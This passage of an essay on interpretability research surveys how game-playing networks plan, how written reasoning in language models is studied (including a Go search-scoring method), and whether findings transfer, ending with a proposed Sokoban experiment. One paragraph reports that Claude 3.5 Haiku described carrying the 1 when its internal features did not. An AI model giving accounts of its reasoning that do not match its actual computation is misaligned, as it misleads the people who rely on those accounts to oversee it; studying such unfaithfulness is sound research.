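Exact rules let researchers define what counts as a mistake. Cao and colleagues could sort every illegal Othello move into one of three kinds, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a step in an argument can go wrong.

In many game positions, a solver or a strong engine also supplies the best move, which Jenner and colleagues needed for their look-ahead puzzles. But a poem has many good endings, and a theorem may have many proofs. If a probe fails to find one particular proof in a model's activations, the model may be following another.

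Finally, a researcher can change one pawn and know what follows, whereas changing one word in a mathematical problem may make it false, trivial or odd, and the model may respond to the oddness. Chawla and colleagues could measure the conflict between two sets of rules square by square, so they could check that a layer marks exactly the squares where the rules conflict. Researchers have no such map of the conflicts between two textbooks. Arithmetic comes closest to games in these respects, which may be one reason its mechanisms are among the best understood in language models.

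### When the model writes out its reasoning

Brinkmann's network has to climb the tree before it outputs anything. A language model that writes out its reasoning can write down each intermediate result and read it back, and it runs through all its layers again for every new word, so its fixed depth no longer limits the number of steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of tree problem with written steps. The model first writes the route from the goal up to the top of the tree, then reverses it, and has to recognise by itself when to switch. The aim is to find out whether longer written reasoning can replace a deeper network.

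Tracing one pass through Leela explains one move, but a model writing a proof produces only a word or part of a word per pass. Its overall strategy lies in how thousands of passes use the text from earlier ones, so researchers have to explain that process too.

A language model's text is easier to read than its activations, but it may not describe the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, but its features did not do this. The model gave that explanation after its answer. Steps written before an answer may be a better guide, because the model takes them as input and they can affect the answer.

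Games can help here too. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, gave language models Go problems in which the player must save or kill a group of stones. Experts and a Go engine had checked the solutions. The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into a tree that shows which first moves it considered, which replies it read out and when it went back to an earlier idea. They then scored how well the model had directed its search:

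score = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R))

W is the share of effort spent on wrong first moves, F is higher when the correct move is considered first, and R is higher the later the correct move appears.

The openly available model Kimi-K2.5 solved 52.0% of the easy problems when given four moves to choose from, where guessing would give 25%, but only 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Its search score also fell, from 39.9 to 26.4. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 80.0% of the easy problems with four options but 19.0% of the hard ones without them. Most models searched more like a program without guidance than like KataGo, and longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search. Google has since released stronger models, so these scores will soon be out of date.

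The method should remain useful after the scores are out of date, but it covers only what the models wrote. Some companies publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, so Bai and colleagues had to analyse those instead. Even the full text does not show whether the model used each step. Researchers could test that by editing the text, much as they patch activations. If a model has written that White's reply kills the group, they could change this to "the group lives" and let the model continue. A model that relies on its written search should then change its move or correct the error.

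### The case for transfer and the case against

There is a good case that findings from games carry over to language models. Brinkmann's network learned to climb from the goal, and the Sokoban network learned to extend routes from both ends, though neither was explicitly trained to do so. Researchers found these procedures and confirmed them by intervention. DT-Net's procedure also worked on mazes eleven times as wide as those in training. Chawla's networks used one internal board for two games when they could have used two. Language models learn from far more varied problems, so they have more to gain from sharing parts, as the "6 plus 9" feature does. On this view, a model that solves hard mathematical problems probably contains many procedures of this kind, and the methods that found the small ones should find the larger ones with enough work.

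The argument against transfer is that each of these networks uses a procedure tied to the layout of one task and mixed with heuristics, so understanding it tells us little about a model that does something else. DT-Net's procedure failed when the start had a second exit, and the 15-puzzle network failed on boards that a child could solve. Leela's look-ahead is clearest after sacrifices, and its later layers sometimes discard a winning move in favour of a safe one. Brinkmann's network guesses when a route is too long. The arithmetic results extend the argument to language models, which learned a collection of rules for addition instead of a general method, despite having every opportunity to learn one.

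The maze results are the strongest challenge to the view that the same methods will reveal flexible reasoning. When Knutson and colleagues made the training more varied, the networks got better at the tasks and stopped resembling any algorithm the researchers knew. If this pattern is general, the methods will work best on narrow networks and worst on the models that reason most flexibly. But Knutson and colleagues compared outputs with known algorithms and did not trace the new networks' activations, so the networks could still be using a procedure that nobody has named.

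To settle the matter, the two sides need a task that is new in a controlled way, and a prediction made from the network's internals before it attempts that task. More examples of success or failure on familiar tasks won't be enough. Sokoban would suit this. Researchers could vary whether the player pushes or pulls boxes, and whether the goal is to put boxes on targets or to clear a path to an exit. Symbols on the board would indicate which rule and goal apply.

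| | Put boxes on targets | Reach the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | Training | Training |
| Pull boxes | Training | Test only |

The researchers would first find the channels and weights that build routes in the three training games. They would use these to predict which levels of the fourth game the network will solve and where it will make mistakes. Then they would run the network on the fourth game without further training.

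If the network has one procedure that takes the rule and the goal as inputs, it should solve many of these levels. The same channels should carry its plans, and erasing them should do as much damage as in the training games. If it has learned a separate set of heuristics for each combination, it should mostly fail, or succeed using channels the researchers had not identified. It might instead plan a sensible route to the exit but treat the boxes as if the player could only push them. That would show that the goal is a separate input to the procedure while the rule is built into it.

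The same design would work for a language model if the four games were described in words and had invented rules unlikely to appear in its training data. Researchers could replace the activations for "pull" with those for "push" and check whether every later step of the model's written plan follows the new rule, or only the steps that mention it.
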